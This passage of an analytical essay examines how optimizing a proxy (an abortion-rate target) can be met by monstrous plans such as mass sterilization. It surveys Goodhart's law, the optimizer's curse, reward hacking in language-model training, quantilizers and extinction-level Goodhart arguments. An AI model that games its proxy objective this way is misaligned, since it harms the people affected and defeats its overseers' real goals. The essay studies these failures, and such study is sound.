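Majumdar and colleagues instead require the controller to leave the other robot some way of meeting its assumptions after any finite series of moves. They call such a controller *non-conflicting*, and for the maze their algorithm finds one that lets both robots make their rounds. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert synthesize "kind" controllers, which never prevent the environment from meeting an assumption, in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (2024). The controllers in *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (2015) go further and help the environment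 where they can, but put their own correctness first.

All of these methods depend on good assumptions. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) warns that engineers may choose assumptions that make a controller possible rather than ones that describe the real environment, in which case a kind controller would protect the wrong assumptions.

### Applying the tests to the abortion target

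For the target "every pregnancy ends in some way other than abortion", the witness test replaces everything after "every pregnancy" with something impossible. The changed sentence is true only if there are no pregnancies. It is true under the plan that ends conception and in the world without people, so the test detects both. A minister who ran the test would learn that the planner's perfect score had nothing to do with how pregnancies end.

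The test does not detect forced births. If the planner makes every pregnant woman carry to term, no pregnancy ends in abortion, so each one counts as a witness. The test checks whether pregnancies occurred, but not how the planner prevented the abortions. A minister who read one woman's full history would notice the coercion only if the records included it.

Requiring one witness is also a weak safeguard, because a planner could let a single couple have a child they want and sterilize everybody else. Requiring more witnesses in effect sets a minimum number of births, and as the table of versions showed, a high enough minimum gives the planner a reason to force women to conceive.

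A more demanding witness would be a woman who is free to have an abortion and decides to give birth. The target becomes "every pregnant woman who is free to have an abortion gives birth". Under forced births no woman is free to have one, so the target holds vacuously and the test detects this. But many people who want to prevent fetal deaths favor legal bans and would reject this version because they do not think women should have that freedom. So the choice of witness depends on the goal, as does the verdict on a plan.

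The test also raises false alarms. If contraception were perfect and everyone who wanted it used it, "no unintended pregnancy ends in abortion" would be vacuously true, and people who want to prevent unintended pregnancy would welcome that. Likewise, nobody dies of smallpox today because nobody catches it, and nobody valued the infections. Removing a precondition is objectionable when people value it for other reasons, or when the means of removing it are wrong in themselves. A health program that counts the infant deaths it averted by preventing conceptions raises the same issue. Pregnancy is a difficult case because people value some pregnancies and want to avoid others, and a planner that sees only the number of abortions cannot tell them apart.

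Majumdar and colleagues' condition handles contraception better. Applied to the ministry, it would require that women always remain able to conceive if they choose to. This would forbid forced sterilization but allow voluntary use of the pill. It would also allow forced births, so it would need a second rule about how pregnancies end.

A measure of what women could have done would also be harder to audit than a birth rate. Majumdar and colleagues show that their condition is not a property of single runs, because it concerns what could still have happened as well as what did. A register of births, like a single run, records only what happened. It might show the same low figure in a country where few women want children and in one where the state has sterilized most women, so an auditor would have to find out what the women could have done.

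### Smart's world-exploder

Moral philosophers found the same structure in the much larger goal of minimizing suffering. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Karl Popper proposed replacing the utilitarian aim of the greatest happiness with the aim of the least avoidable suffering for all. In reply, R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) imagined a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Using it would prevent the suffering that will certainly occur before everyone now alive dies naturally. Anyone whose only principle is to minimize suffering must therefore say that the ruler has a duty to use the weapon, though Smart thought that doing so would be plainly wicked.

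Each being adds zero or more to total suffering, so the total reaches its minimum, zero, in a world with no beings. Smart also argued that the principle would support abortion if doctors had a harmless method. A planner that minimized suffering would therefore favor abortions that a planner minimizing the abortion rate would prevent, but both could produce a world without people.

Knutsson's *The world destruction argument* (2019) traces the argument to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it against his own view in 1955. Knutsson calls it the most common objection to negative utilitarianism, the theory that the only duty is to minimize suffering. A minister who is shown the sterilization plan can reply that the abortion rate was only a proxy, but negative utilitarians can't say the same of suffering, because reducing it is their actual goal.

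Popper had other principles, including tolerance for the tolerant and opposition to tyranny, and Smart admitted that these might condemn his "benevolent world-exploder". He answered that these principles rest on the misery that tyranny causes in the long run, and that the explosion would leave no long run. This answer works against a rule justified only by reducing suffering, since such a rule lapses when breaking it would reduce suffering more. Someone who thinks tyranny wrong in itself, as Popper may have, can reject it. Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, wrote in his own *Negative utilitarianism* that charity should keep readers from taking Popper for a negative utilitarian in this sense.

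According to some replies, killing everyone would not minimize suffering. If only humans died, there would be more room for wild animals, many of which suffer badly, and no humans left to help them. If all sentient life on Earth died, creatures that suffer could evolve again. Knutsson also lists considerations on the other side, such as the suffering humans might spread by colonizing space, and leaves the question open. These replies have some force against Smart's own example, in which the weapon kills only humans, but none against a weapon that ends all sentient life for good.

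Other replies accept that the killing would be right and try to make this less shocking. Knutsson thinks the strongest is that killing to prevent something worse is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, as when a police officer shoots someone who is about to murder a bystander. The comparison is weak in one respect, because most of the people the ruler would kill threaten nobody and want to go on living. Knutsson also holds that positive well-being does not exist and that the experiences people call good are only free of trouble, which would mean the dead lose nothing of positive value. He concedes that he and those who disagree have reached fundamental judgments and that he does not know what more to say.

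Another defense is that a good negative utilitarian would develop habits and rules that stop her from killing. Knutsson rejects this because, under the theory, killing would still be right whenever it led to the least suffering, whatever her habits.

Knutsson's main argument compares negative utilitarianism with traditional utilitarianism, which counts happiness as well as suffering. Smart thought the traditional theory did better because destroying humanity also destroys a great deal of happiness. Knutsson answers with an argument Dale Jamieson described in 1984, that traditional utilitarianism would approve of painlessly killing everyone if slightly happier beings took their place. If happiness counts, an empty world no longer gets the best score, but killing everyone can still be part of the best plan. Knutsson concludes only that the world-destruction argument gives no reason to prefer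 traditional to negative utilitarianism. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill everyone in either case can reject both theories.

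## What changes as the target is pursued harder

The abortion rate is a reasonable proxy when comparing the plans that governments ordinarily consider. In wealthy countries, for example, it fell along with unintended pregnancies over the 25 years to 2014. But the rate reaches its minimum if the state sterilizes everyone, and at that point it is useless as a proxy. Its usefulness therefore depends heavily on how hard the planner searches for ways to lower it.

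*Optimization pressure* is how thoroughly a planner searches the available plans and how strongly it favors the best-scoring one. Suppose 1 plan in 10,000 ends conception and scores best, and the rest are ordinary policies. A planner draws some plans at random and adopts the one with the lowest predicted abortion rate.

| Plans drawn | Chance that the planner ends conception |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
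| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

Every row uses the same measure and the same set of possible plans. A ministry that looked at 100 plans each time would usually get good results, and might conclude that a more thorough search would get better ones.

Pursuing a measure may not advance the goal, even when progress toward the goal usually improves the measure. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, illustrates this with smiles. People who became truly happy would smile more, but a machine that maximized smiles might fill the world with molecular smiley faces without making anyone happier.

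### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people using it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits the best-known version to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern's version is more sweeping, since Goodhart wrote only of a tendency. Neither version specifies how much pressure causes the collapse or why it happens.

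Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four reasons.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If a ministry copies the program of the district with the lowest abortion rate, that rate may be partly due to luck, because a very good score usually reflects some error. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most basic kind and argue that no inexact measure can avoid it.

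*Extremal* Goodhart arises because a measure tends to take extreme values only in unusual circumstances, where its old relation to the goal may no longer hold. Sometimes people simplified the relation by leaving out a factor too small to notice in their data. In an ordinary country, the state has made few women infertile, so a statistician relating the abortion rate to women's control over pregnancy could safely ignore them. In other cases, a different process takes over beyond some point. Better contraception might reduce the rate from 46 to 12, but reducing it to zero would probably require force.

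*Causal* Goodhart occurs when an intervention breaks the link between measure and goal. Some women with unintended pregnancies have abortions at clinics, which adds to the abortion rate. Closing the clinics breaks this causal chain in the middle, so the rate can fall while unintended pregnancies stay as common as before. An official who alters the published figure breaks the chain at the end. The planner may also act on a common cause of measure and goal, such as the number of conceptions, which affects both abortions and wanted births.

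*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with aims of their own. If a ministry rewards clinics for low numbers, some clinics may misreport theirs. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this kind with Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more others will be tempted to corrupt it. They also discuss the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story from colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Similarly, if a ministry paid women to cancel booked abortions, some might book one only to cancel it.

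Ending conception is mainly a case of extremal Goodhart, because it creates conditions that nobody had in mind when they adopted the abortion rate as a proxy. It is also causal, because it removes a cause shared by abortions and wanted births. It does not depend on noise. It becomes adversarial only if the planner has its own reasons for wanting a low rate, as a contractor would if the ministry paid it according to the rate. Manheim and Garrabrant note that these kinds often occur together.

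### Picking the best of several noisy scores

Regressional Goodhart is the easiest kind to calculate. Suppose a ministry tries ten programs, each of which lowers the abortion rate by 1 per 1,000 women. The evaluations are right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The largest measured fall among the ten will typically be about 2.5. With 100 such programs it would be about 3.5, and with 1,000 about 4.2, although the true effect of each program is still 1.

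Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*. Arbital compares it to an auction in which every bidder estimates the value of an item correctly on average. The winner has probably overestimated it, because she won by estimating high.

The curse is worse when some estimates are much less reliable than others. An example from Arbital can be adapted to abortion rates. Five well-studied programs each lower the rate by 1, and the errors in their evaluations have a standard deviation of 0.2. Five poorly studied programs each raise the rate by 2, and their errors have a standard deviation of 10. A ministry that picks the program with the largest estimated reduction will, about nine times in ten, choose one that raises the rate.

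The usual remedy is to discount impressive results according to how noisy they are. If true effects are normally distributed around zero, the formula is:

> expected true effect = measured effect × variance of true effects ÷ (variance of true effects + variance of errors)

If true effects and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, a measured fall of 3 suggests a true fall of 1.5. If the errors instead have a standard deviation of 10, a measured fall of 9 suggests a true fall of only about 0.09. The ministry would then prefer the well-studied programs. But it needs to know both variances, and according to Arbital, a search over a very large number of plans will tend to find those whose uncertainty the ministry has underestimated.

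Arbital credits Garrabrant with the observation that picking the top score is still the best strategy if all the evaluations are equally noisy and everything is normally distributed. The winning program will disappoint the ministry, but no other choice would have been better on average. The optimizer's curse alone therefore doesn't explain how pursuing a measure could leave people worse off than when they started.

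### A proxy that leaves something out

Serious harm becomes possible when the measure omits something people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, using a model of a person and a machine that acts for her. The model makes four main assumptions.

1. The person cares about several attributes of the world. Her utility, which is a number for how good the world is by her lights, rises with each of them.
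2. Resources are limited, and more of any attribute uses up some of them.
3. Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
4. The machine's proxy counts only some of the attributes. The machine keeps raising the proxy until it gets as close as possible to the highest value it can reach.

If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out will be at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the machine could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise a counted attribute, and get a better score, so the state would not be final.

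The final state may not be bad, since some floors are harmless. The main theorem gives the condition under which it must be. Write *s* for a state of the world, *U*(*s*) for the person's utility, and *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 for the limit on resources. The condition is:

> for every level *u*, the set of states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* is compact

Loosely, the condition is that anyone who changes the world far enough in any direction ends up somewhere impossible or undesirable. If it holds, then for any level of utility, however low, the machine will eventually push the person's utility down to it, provided that an omitted attribute's minimum value is low enough. The theorem also shows that this harm is not guaranteed without the condition. The condition holds, for example, when each attribute contributes separately to utility and to resource use, each unit of an attribute uses at least some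 minimum amount of resources, and each extra unit of resources spent on an attribute adds less and less utility, with the gain approaching zero.

Suppose a ministry divides 100 units of effort between preventing abortions (*x*) and protecting women's freedom to have children (*y*), and its utility is √*x* + √*y*. It starts with *x* = 20 and *y* = 80, for a utility of about 13.4. A planner who counts only *x* then shifts effort towards it. Utility rises to about 14.1 at *x* = 50, falls back to 13.4 at *x* = 80, and drops to 10 at *x* = 100. Because the proxy and utility rise together until *x* = 50, the ministry could easily take the early results as proof that the target works.

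In this example the loss stops at 10 because *y* cannot fall below zero. In reality, how much worse it could get depends on how bad it is for women to lose all freedom to have children, which most people would consider very bad.

The model fits the abortion case imperfectly because the abortion rate cannot fall below zero. The model treats every small improvement as worth making, however much it harms the omitted attributes, but a planner that reached zero by harmless means would have no reason to go further. Voluntary contraception cannot reduce the rate to zero, however, since methods fail and not every abortion follows an unintended pregnancy. A planner that considers only the rate will therefore sacrifice anything else to prevent the remaining abortions.

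### How large the errors can be

Another line of research treats whatever the measure leaves out or gets wrong as a random error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *M* is a plan's score, *G* is how well it serves the goal, and *ξ* is the error. They calculate the correlation between *M* and *G* within the top-scoring fraction of plans as that fraction shrinks. Goodhart's law is *weak* if the correlation goes to zero, which makes further selection useless, and *strong* if it becomes negative, which makes further selection harmful.

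Which of these happens depends on the *tails*, or how quickly the chance of an extreme value falls as the value grows. A normal distribution has a thin tail. A power law has a thick one, where an error twice as large might be only eight times less likely, however large the error already is. The table gives El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results for errors that are independent of the goal.

| Goal | Error | What happens as selection becomes stricter |
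|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The correlation fades very slowly, and the average goal keeps rising |
| Bounded | Exponential | The average goal rises and then levels off |
| Bounded | Power law | The average goal rises, then falls back to where it was without selection |
| Power law | Power law with a sufficiently thinner tail | The correlation approaches 1 |
| Power law | Power law with a sufficiently thicker tail | The correlation becomes negative |

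A power-law error can make the correlation negative because the higher the minimum an error must reach, the further it exceeds that minimum on average. With the power law just described, errors of at least 10 average 15, and errors of at least 11 average 16.5. If the ministry considers only plans that score at least 11, a plan with a true value of 1 needs an error of at least 10 to qualify, so such plans score 16 on average. A worthless plan needs an error of at least 11, so the worthless plans that qualify average 16.5, slightly more than the better plans.

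El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb from the cases with thick-tailed errors. If the correlation between measure and goal is *ρ* across all plans, it can be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction than √(1/*ρ*² − 1). For a correlation of 0.9, which is high for social science, this fraction is about 48 percent, so the ministry should discard no more than the worse half of its plans. For 0.99 it is 14 percent. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

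With normal errors, by contrast, their formula allows selecting roughly one plan in 50 billion at a correlation of 0.99 before the measure stops being informative among the plans that remain. A ministry that knows only the correlation therefore can't tell how hard to pursue the target. The rule of thumb is also too cautious in some thick-tailed cases. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, where both goal and error follow power laws, the rule suggests stopping at about one plan in 256, but the harm begins at about one in 4 million.

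El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever he has already seen. The measure underestimates this shift. Across 100,000 candidate versions of the system, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the version that scored best on the measure achieved less than 2 percent of the goal's highest value. They don't present this toy example as strong evidence about real systems, but it does suggest how a plan that changes the people it serves could produce the large errors described in their theory.

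In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) apply similar mathematics to a common way of training language models. Developers train the model to score well on a learned estimate of people's ratings, and add a penalty for departing from its earlier behavior. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail if errors in the score are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The model can then achieve a very high average score by producing an extreme output so rarely that its average departure from earlier behavior is tiny. For example, one output in 1,000 that scores 10,000 adds 10 to the average. The true value of the model's work may be no higher than before training, an outcome they call catastrophic Goodhart.

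The same weakness would affect a rule that a planner must stay close to ordinary practice *on average*. The planner could obey it by running 999 districts normally and doing something extreme in the last one.

Kwa and colleagues find a similar contrast when someone accepts any plan that scores above a threshold. Both results assume that errors in the score are independent of a plan's true value. If the errors have much heavier tails than the true value, raising the threshold eventually yields plans that are no better on average than plans chosen at random. If the errors have thin enough tails and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted plans rises without limit.

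Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues give an example in which dropping it changes the result even though no tail is heavy. Plans' true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Scores are noisy for mediocre plans, those with true values between −1 and 1, and exact for all others. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre plans with large positive errors, so the average true value cannot rise much above 1, however high the threshold.

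Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, also drop the assumption that goal and error are independent. They find that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both have light tails. This finding is compatible with Kwa and colleagues' example because Majka and El-Mhamdi study the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring plans, while Kwa and colleagues calculate the average true value.

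In the abortion case, the error is not independent of the goal. The plans whose scores most exceed their real value are the ones that take away people's ability to have children, and these are also among the worst plans by any of the usual goals. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the average goal can fall without limit in a case like this, where the worst plans have the thickest-tailed errors. Their result holds even though the errors average zero at every level of the goal, so routine checks for bias would not detect the problem.

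### When pursuing a proxy still helps

Pursuing a proxy does not always do harm. A measure can remain useful under strong pressure if its errors are thin-tailed compared with the goal and roughly independent of it, or if the best plans are better than the rest by more than the uncertainty in their scores. Many ordinary choices are like this. For example, a hospital comparing three kinds of contraceptive by the pregnancies they prevent has little opportunity to find an extreme error.

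Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give other conditions under which every improvement in the proxy is a real improvement. Everything the proxy omits stays exactly as it was, and the proxy weighs the rest as the person would. A program that makes contraception available to people who want it comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, since it leaves women free to have children. But it is hard to tell a machine to leave everything else alone, because nobody can list everything else.

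People can also revise the proxy as they go, but in the worst case this doesn't help. The machine could destroy something valuable for a tiny gain before anyone reacts, so the only sure way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add an assumption that the machine never wastes resources. If the proxy then counts the attributes on which an extra unit of resources currently does the most good, small improvements in the proxy are guaranteed to be real improvements. In the example with 100 units of effort, an extra unit at the start does twice as much good if the ministry spends it on preventing abortions rather than on the other use. Once the split is even, an extra unit does equal good in either use, and the ministry should stop.

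Revising the proxy over time works only if the machine changes the world slowly enough for people to respond and does not interfere with their revisions. If the machine also keeps the omitted attributes fixed at each step, a suitable series of proxies leads to the best possible state. A ministry that reviewed its target every year could approximate this for contraception, but not for a plan that sterilized everyone in the first year.

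### Settling for less than the best score

If the danger comes from searching too hard, a natural response is to search less hard, which Arbital calls "mild optimization". The simplest version is to ask for a satisfactory level instead of the lowest one. The ministry might ask for an abortion rate below 15, for instance. Decision theorists call a planner that accepts any plan meeting such a level a *satisficer*.

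A satisficer would accept a plan that ends conception, because a rate of zero is below 15, but it has no reason to prefer that plan. Its safety depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans. If it starts with familiar policies and stops at the first that works, it will probably never consider sterilization. If it chooses at random among 500 acceptable plans, one of which ends conception, the risk is 1 in 500. But if the ministry asks for a rate below 1, which only that plan achieves, the satisficer will choose it every time, as a maximizer would.

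Kwa and colleagues' results for thresholds can describe a satisficer that picks at random among acceptable plans. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the acceptable level is set high enough, its choices are no better than plans picked at random from all those available. The ministry therefore has to set a modest level, which requires some idea of what ordinary plans can achieve.

Another option is to stop the search early. In the table at the start of this section, a planner that stopped after 100 random plans had a 1 percent chance of choosing the plan that ends conception. In general, if a planner picks the best of *n* random plans, its chance of choosing any particular plan is at most *n* times the chance of drawing that plan on a single draw.

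This limit applies only when the planner draws plans at random. A planner that repeatedly improves one plan may need only 100 steps to reach a result so extreme that random drawing would take billions of attempts to find it. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to how much optimization pressure the planner has applied.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more precise way to limit the search. Her *quantilizer* chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction *q* of ordinary plans. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the problem it addresses with a machine whose task is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it accidentally causes a crash.

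Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the definition using a *baseline*, a probability distribution over plans based on human demonstrations.

1. Rank the plans in the baseline by score.
2. Keep the best-scoring plans that together make up a fraction *q* of the baseline's probability.
3. Choose one of these at random, in proportion to its baseline probability.

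When *q* = 1, the quantilizer imitates the baseline. As *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer restricted to plans that occur in the baseline.

Suppose again that 1 baseline plan in 10,000 ends conception and that this plan scores best. A maximizer always chooses it. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 chooses among the best 100 plans in every 10,000, so it ends conception 1 percent of the time. With *q* = 0.1 the chance is 0.1 percent, and with *q* = 0.001 it is 10 percent.

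The general bound follows from the definition. A quantilizer can make any plan at most 1/*q* times as likely as it is in the baseline. Let the cost of a plan be any harm that the score leaves out, with no plan having a negative cost. Multiplying each plan's cost by its probability and adding up gives:

> average cost under the quantilizer ≤ average cost under the baseline ÷ *q*

Suppose ending conception does 1,000,000 units of harm and every other plan does none. The average harm is then 100 under the baseline, 10,000 under a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01, and 1,000,000 under a maximizer. The bound holds even if the ministry doesn't know which plan is dangerous or what the danger is. It is also stronger than a penalty on the average departure from ordinary practice, because it limits how much more likely each plan can become.

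Carey restates Taylor's proof that no other method offers a better guarantee than a quantilizer if the omitted part of the goal can only make plans worse than their scores suggest, or better by at most a fixed amount. He then shows that if omitted benefits can be arbitrarily large, only pure imitation of the baseline still has a guarantee. Baseline plans may then look fine on average only because a few low-scoring ones do great unmeasured good, which offsets great unmeasured harm from the high-scoring ones. The quantilizer discards the low-scoring plans and keeps the harmful ones. If instead the omitted harm has a known limit, either imitation or full maximization offers a better guarantee than a quantilizer. Carey's tests on three simple computer games gave mixed results.

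The most serious objection is that the baseline must already be safe. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act on, compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one. It then raises the question of where a trusted heap would come from. A ministry could use plans that governments have adopted in the past, but some governments have coerced women. If 1 baseline plan in 100 were coercive and these plans scored best, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would choose a coercive plan every time.

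The ministry also has to choose *q*. Lowering it seems to improve results while the risk grows, and *Embedded Agency* warns that the eventual failure may be sudden. A quantilizer also has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers, so it might choose a plan that hands the whole problem to a contractor who minimizes the abortion rate by any available means.

Nobody would accept the 1 percent chance in the worked example that the state sterilizes the whole population, and a ministry that used the same quantilizer every year for 50 years would have about a 40 percent chance of choosing that plan at least once. A 1 in 10,000 chance under the baseline would already be far too high for a harm this large. Quantilizers are more useful against moderate harms that nobody has noticed, because a minister can reject a plan that she recognizes as monstrous.

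A quantilizer also can't choose a plan that is absent from the baseline, so it would never invent a new kind of contraceptive. The reference entry *Quantilization* on LessWrong, a discussion site about AI and rationality, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### Whether anyone can find the breaking point

All these methods would be easier to use if the ministry knew how hard it could pursue its measure before the measure stopped tracking the goal. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can know this in advance. The effect of pursuing the measure harder depends on how the tails of the error, which is the difference between the measure and the goal, compare with the tails of the goal. Calculating the error's tails requires an exact mathematical description of the goal, and anyone who had that description would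 not need a proxy.

Maier and colleagues think it plausible that strong optimization pressure on general-purpose AI systems will be harmful by default, because human preferences have many aspects that a measure leaves out and the error can grow along any of them. They recommend limiting optimization, either by stopping early enough to leave a safety margin or by restricting what the system can learn. They acknowledge that the underlying theorems cover only particular families of distributions, so their view that harm is the default goes beyond what has been proved.

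The argument is a strong reason not to trust a calculation of the breaking point. But people can often recognize a failure without being able to define the goal, just as almost any minister who saw the sterilization plan would reject it. A ministry could have people judge a sample of plans at each level of the score, and stop pushing for higher scores when the top-scoring plans begin to look worse. This would work best for errors that grow gradually. It would probably miss a plan as rare as 1 in 10,000, since a sample of 100 plans would include it only about 1 percent of the time.

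The argument also makes its own recommendation hard to follow, because someone who can't locate the breaking point can't tell whether they have left a large enough safety margin before it. The ministry can still take small, reversible steps and check the results of each before taking the next. With contraception programs, an error found this way means a year or two of poor results. But sterilization is mostly irreversible, so the check would come too late for the women affected by the first step.

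## Whether a finite specification can exclude every unwanted route

A ministry that does not trust itself to stop searching in time might try to write a better specification, with enough conditions that it would accept even the best-scoring plan. People who doubt that this can work make claims of very different strength:

- Some specifications fail.
- Any specification that people could write in practice fails under enough optimization pressure. Call this the *practical claim*.
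- No finite specification could succeed. Call this the *impossibility claim*.

The abortion example proves only that some specifications fail, because it tests a single careless instruction.

A finite specification can exclude every unwanted route when the possible plans are few enough to list. Suppose the law lets a ministry fund one of twelve programs and do nothing else. Officials can read all twelve, cross out the ones they would reject, and let the planner pick the remaining program that would produce the lowest abortion rate. The planner can then pick an unwanted program only if the officials misjudged it.

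In principle, the same method can produce a correct specification for any finite number of plans, but it soon becomes impractical. If a plan consists of 40 yes-or-no decisions, there are about 1.1 trillion possible plans. A file with one bit for each, marking it acceptable or not, would take up 137 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. But an official who judged one plan a second, day and night, would need about 35,000 years to fill it in.

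An infinite number of possible plans doesn't prove that a finite specification can't exclude every unwanted one, because a single condition can exclude infinitely many plans. For example, the condition "change nothing" excludes every plan to end conception, but it also excludes every useful plan. The harder question is whether people can write a specification that excludes the bad plans and still leaves the planner free to find good ones.

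### Instructions that depend on what nobody mentions

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines being asked to teach the children a game. He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the person who asked objects that he didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether that person must have thought of dice, and excluded them, when he gave the order. Surely he need not have, yet his objection is fair. In the same way, a minister who never thought of universal sterilization can truthfully say she didn't mean it.

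In *Literal Meaning* (1978), John Searle imagines ordering a hamburger, medium rare, with ketchup and mustard, and getting one that is a mile wide or encased in a cubic yard of hard plastic. The wording of the order excludes neither. Searle argues that a sentence has a definite application only against background assumptions, and that nobody can write all of these down, because each statement of an assumption depends on further assumptions.

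This is perhaps the best argument for the impossibility claim, but it concerns only what words specify on their own. Customers get edible hamburgers because waiters share their background assumptions, so a finite instruction can succeed if whoever carries it out supplies what it leaves unsaid. A formal target avoids Searle's problem differently, because a program can add up the entries in an abortion register and check whether the total has fallen without those assumptions. But the total may not be what the minister cares about.

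In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of rules *open texture* and gave two reasons for it. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts. Because they haven't foreseen the toy car, they also haven't decided whether quiet in the park matters more than the children's fun.

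Hart's point about undecided aims is a particular problem for a ministry whose supporters want a low abortion rate for different reasons. A complete specification would have to settle cases on which they disagree, and careful drafting cannot do that until they reach a decision.

Homicide law relies on readers to reject absurd interpretations. Read literally, a statute against causing another person's death would forbid having children, since everyone who is born will die. No court reads it that way. A drafter who didn't want to rely on a sensible reader could forbid only acts that make a particular person die earlier than she otherwise would have. This would exempt parents, because without them the child would not have lived at all. But the drafter would then have to define "person" and "otherwise", and say how large a risk is too large, since anyone who drives a car slightly raises the chance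 that somebody dies early.

Neither version of the law stops a planner from ending conception. A population could obey the literal version only by having no children, and the revised version allows sterilization as long as nobody dies from it.

Legal systems cope with the open texture of rules because judges can interpret a rule when an unforeseen case arises, and legislatures can amend it afterwards. Both remedies work only if such cases arise one at a time and do limited damage. Tax law needs constant amendment because well-paid advisers search it for gaps. A planner that searched just as hard and then acted once, on a whole population, might do damage that no later amendment could repair.

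### The outcome pump and the next open route

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary *outcome pump*, a device with no mind to interpret a request, which resets time until a chosen kind of outcome occurs. The user sets the chance of a reset for each outcome. If the device resets 99 percent of the time after a coin lands heads and 1 percent of the time after it lands tails, tails becomes 99 times as likely as heads.

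A user in a wheelchair wants to get his mother out of a burning building. The device doesn't accept English, so he specifies the goal using her distance from the center of the building, with fewer resets the farther away she is. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he had added a condition against explosions, she might have fallen from a second-story window and broken her neck.

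The condition against explosions removes one way of scoring well but doesn't fix the cause of the failure, which is that the specification measures her distance and doesn't measure whether she survives. The planner then chooses the *nearest unblocked route*, the best-scoring plan that the patches still allow. This plan often resembles the forbidden one, because plans with similar scores tend to get them in similar ways. If the ministry bans surgical sterilization, the planner might put a contraceptive drug in the water supply. If the ministry bans drugging people without their consent, the planner might house men and women in separate towns. If the ministry bans that too, the planner might impose ruinous fines for pregnancy.

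The number of patches needed depends on how much each one excludes. Suppose 10,000 plans score better than the best plan the ministry would accept. If each patch removes one of them, the ministry needs 10,000 patches, but if each removes half of those that remain, it needs only 14. A requirement that every woman stay able to conceive if she chooses would exclude the surgery, the drug and the separate towns together, though probably not the fines. But a broad patch can exclude too much. A ban on anything that affects fertility would exclude all of these plans except the fines, and would also exclude ordinary contraception.

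*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* also lists other things the son cares about. He wants his mother to escape without burns or trauma, and he would let the family dog die to save her, though he would rather not. Yudkowsky argues that a wish containing every such judgment would become a giant table, and that no wish smaller than a whole human morality is safe. But he also says that a finite description of all a person's judgments exists, because a brain is not infinitely complicated. He therefore defends something close to the practical claim but rejects the impossibility claim.

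He also allows that one short wish is safe, which is to ask a genie that shares the user's values to do what the user should wish for. The wish can be short because the genie already has the values. Whether AI systems can follow such an instruction is a question for experiments.

The essay goes too far in concluding that no wish to the outcome pump is safe. Suppose that without the device, firefighters would rescue the mother 1 time in 10, and an explosion would throw her clear 1 time in a million. The explosion becomes more likely than a rescue only if the device favors it more than 100,000 times as strongly. If the son asks only that she be outside within 20 minutes, the device favors both outcomes equally, and a rescue remains 100,000 times as likely as the explosion. But if each extra yard of distance sharply lowers the chance of a reset, the explosion may become more likely. The wish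 that she only be outside is safe for much the same reason as a quantilizer with a good baseline, and both become dangerous when no ordinary route is likely to work.

### Extinction-level Goodhart's Law

A much stronger version of the practical claim is that the failures would kill everyone. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) define *Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* as the hypothesis that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. They study a weak version, which concerns only the limit of extreme optimization and leaves open whether anyone will build so powerful an optimizer and how much optimization would be needed. They give a representative argument for it with four premises.

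1. Attempts to specify human values will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of fundamental physics.
2. An imperfect goal gives an unconstrained agent a reason to disrupt its environment, because it can modify almost anything or take it apart for resources.
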